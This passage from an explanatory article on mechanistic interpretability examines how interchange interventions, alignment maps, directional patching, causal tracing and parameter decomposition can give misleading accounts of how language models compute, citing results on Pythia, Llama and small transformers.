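Now suppose we copy only h₁, from an input that begins (0, 1). Its first pair doesn't match either, so the algorithm's answer is still "no". But h₁ becomes 0, and because h₂ was already 0, the network answers "yes". So h₁ is a but-for cause of the original "no", but by itself it doesn't correspond to any step of the algorithm. Researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

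Training rarely produces such tidy groups of neurons. Geiger and other researchers could not find any in a network trained on this task, but the algorithm fit once they allowed directions as variables. They used an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activation as a new set of variables. Researchers swap some of these variables between runs, then convert the result back into neuron values. Distributed alignment search looks for a rotation of the activation that makes the results of these swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats such distributed features as the typical case in its formal theory.

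An alignment map can also make a system appear to take steps it never takes. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, directly from all four inputs. The second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so a reversible map can recover B₂, whether the second pair matches, from them. Under that map, the circuit follows the three-step algorithm even though no part of it compares only the last two objects. To imitate a change in B₁, we would have to change D₁ and also rewrite the equation for D₂. It is debatable whether this circuit implements the algorithm.

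### Can any algorithm fit any network?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, had already raised this problem, arguing that on a loose enough definition, the claim that a physical system implements a computation is trivial. A common reply was to require that the system and the computation also match under counterfactual changes, which is what interchange interventions test.

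Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this requirement isn't enough if any reversible map is allowed. An alignment map that passes every interchange test exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
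- In every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof works because a swap usually creates a combination of variables that no natural input produces. The map can be chosen to convert that combination into any activation, including one that gives the output the algorithm requires. Because activations never lose information about the input, the map can in effect look up the right output for each swap. The resulting agreement comes from the map, so it isn't evidence of how the network computes.

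Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption can fail in theory, but large language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

The experiments also included networks that couldn't do the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. On the task with two pairs, a flexible map reached more than 80% accuracy on an untrained network. On the two-name task, the algorithm's one internal variable recorded whether the names came in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Flexible maps fitted this algorithm almost perfectly to untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

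The largest of these models began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training, even before that point. Linear maps fitted it almost perfectly only at the end of training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

One response is to allow only linear maps. This would have avoided the false matches on the untrained Pythia models, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Some small recurrent networks have learned to store sequences in ways that no linear map can separate. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find linear maps intuitively more convincing, but say they can't justify the intuition formally.

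Another response is to test the map on new inputs. The maps for the two-name task worked on new prompts containing familiar names. They had low accuracy on names absent from training, as we would expect if they had memorised names instead of finding how the model represents their order. Geiger and colleagues also think that prediction and generalisation are the best way to approach which maps to allow. But a test set has to differ from the training set in the right way, since new prompts with the same names would not have exposed this problem.

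### Patches that work through an unused route

Even a single direction can pass an interchange test for the wrong reason. Suppose a network completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Its activation contains three numbers:

- a is 1 for Rome and −1 for Paris, but later layers ignore it.
- b is 0 on every natural input, although later layers would respond to any other value.
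- c is 1 for Rome and −1 for Paris, and the network uses it to choose the answer.

The answer is "Rome" if c + 2b is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. We run the Colosseum prompt and patch in values from the Louvre prompt:

| Patched | a | b | c | c + 2b | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rome |
| a | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rome |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rome |
| The direction halfway between a and b | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | Paris |
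| c | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | Paris |

A patch along the halfway direction has to lower a + b from 1 to −1 by changing both numbers equally, so it lowers each by 1. A difference in a, which doesn't affect the answer, therefore causes the patch to change b, which does. A search for directions that change the answer could easily return this one, although the network never uses b and the patch doesn't change c.

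Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. This illusion is a special case of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues later described.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues objected in 2024 that a direction isn't misleading merely because later layers ignore part of it. If the network instead stored the landmark equally in a and b, and later layers read only b, the halfway direction would be exactly how the network represents the landmark, even though half of it would have no effect. The objection is sound, but we can still tell the two cases apart here, because patching b alone would change the answer if b carried the landmark, and in the table it doesn't.

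The direction that changes the output may be one the model normally uses rather than a dormant one. In *Parasite Features* (2026), Sutter, Yao and colleagues looked in the language model Pythia-1B for the absurd rule that "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" takes a plural one. Their alignment map made the model behave under patching as if it followed this rule. The map connected a direction that separates the two genders to one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural, a combination they call a parasite feature. Because the model uses the second direction whenever a subject really is plural, a patched activation may look normal, and a check for unusual activations could miss the problem.

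These maps were linear, rotating the activation and then stretching and slanting just two of its dimensions. Rotations alone had weaker effects in the experiments, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that, under stricter conditions, rotations can also produce parasite features.

The same researchers found a more plausible example in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A natural hypothesis is that the model records whether to carry a 1. If so, patching this record from "18 + 11" into "27 + 64" should change the answer from 91 to 81, because 8 + 1 needs no carry. Their map reliably produced such changes. But when they removed the two dimensions the map used, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. They could also use the same carry information to add or subtract amounts other than 10.

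The model may still record the carry in some other way. Self-repair could also hide the effect of the removal, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge, so they also moved activations around the two-dimensional plane and recorded the output at each point. With ordinary subject–verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. With the two parasite features, all the prompts lay in a region where the output didn't change, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

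*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even if it plays no part in the model's normal computation.

### Locating facts and editing them

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT models recall facts. They added noise to a prompt, then restored activations to see which ones brought back the correct answer. The results pointed to MLP layers in the middle of the network, and editing the weights of such a layer could change a fact the model recalled. This seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

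In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the results of causal tracing hardly predicted which layer was best to edit. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little effect.

Makelov and colleagues offered an explanation later that year. The usual edit makes an MLP layer add a chosen pattern to its output when the subject appears, which is much like patching a direction. The edit can therefore change the answer through a route the network doesn't normally use to recall the fact. A successful edit shows that a layer can influence the answer, but the network may have retrieved the original fact from somewhere else.

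### Removing unimportant parts in every combination

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for a network's natural parts in its weights instead of its activations. They split each weight matrix into a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads a single direction from the layer's input and writes a single direction to its output. A second network predicts which subcomponents matter at each word.

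Under their test, subcomponents are unimportant only if removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, leaves the output the same. The important ones must therefore be enough to produce that output whatever strength, from 0 to 1, each of the others has.

Combinations matter because parts can cancel each other out, as v₂ and v₃ do in the XOR network. Both would seem unimportant if we removed only the whole group, but both are important under the stricter test.

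The strict test also excludes explanations that merely memorise. We could invent one part for each input, designed to give the right output for that input alone, and call all the other parts unimportant for that input. This would reproduce every output without explaining anything about the network. But the invented parts would probably interfere with one another when several were present, so the explanation would fail the test.

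There are far too many combinations to try them all, so during training Bushnaq and colleagues test random ones and also use gradients to search step by step for the one that increases the error most. The training also rewards using few subcomponents on each input.

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and on average 205 of them were important at each word. Many of those in the attention layers spanned several heads, so a trace with one variable per head would have cut across them. The table gives the model's prediction error and the point in the original model's training when its error was equally low:

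| Version of the model | Error | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with some importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents loses much of what the model learned in the last 88% of its training. With the same number of active parts, the method still did better than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained on the same objective.

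The search for damaging combinations exposed a larger problem. This is how far the worst combination it found moved the output distribution, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the search could make the model much worse than random guessing by removing only subcomponents that the method had classified as unimportant. The explanation therefore fails its own test if the search runs long enough.

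Bushnaq and colleagues want greater but not complete robustness. Many inactive parts each add a little noise, and a determined search can combine that noise into a large change. Ruling this out might require counting nearly every part as important. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model, but they have no settled rule for how much robustness is enough.

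A trace that passes the test in full may still not list every cause. In the network y = A ∧ (B ∨ C), changing C doesn't affect the output as long as A and B remain, and the preference for fewer parts favours treating C as unimportant. The trace would then omit half of a joint cause.

The method also identifies parts without fully explaining how they work together. Bushnaq and colleagues draw attribution graphs between subcomponents, but say these graphs don't yet describe what happens when several subcomponents feed the same neuron and its activation function combines their effects. As a first practical test, they edited a single subcomponent and changed how the model predicts emoticons. The puzzle over editing facts is a reason to interpret this result cautiously too.
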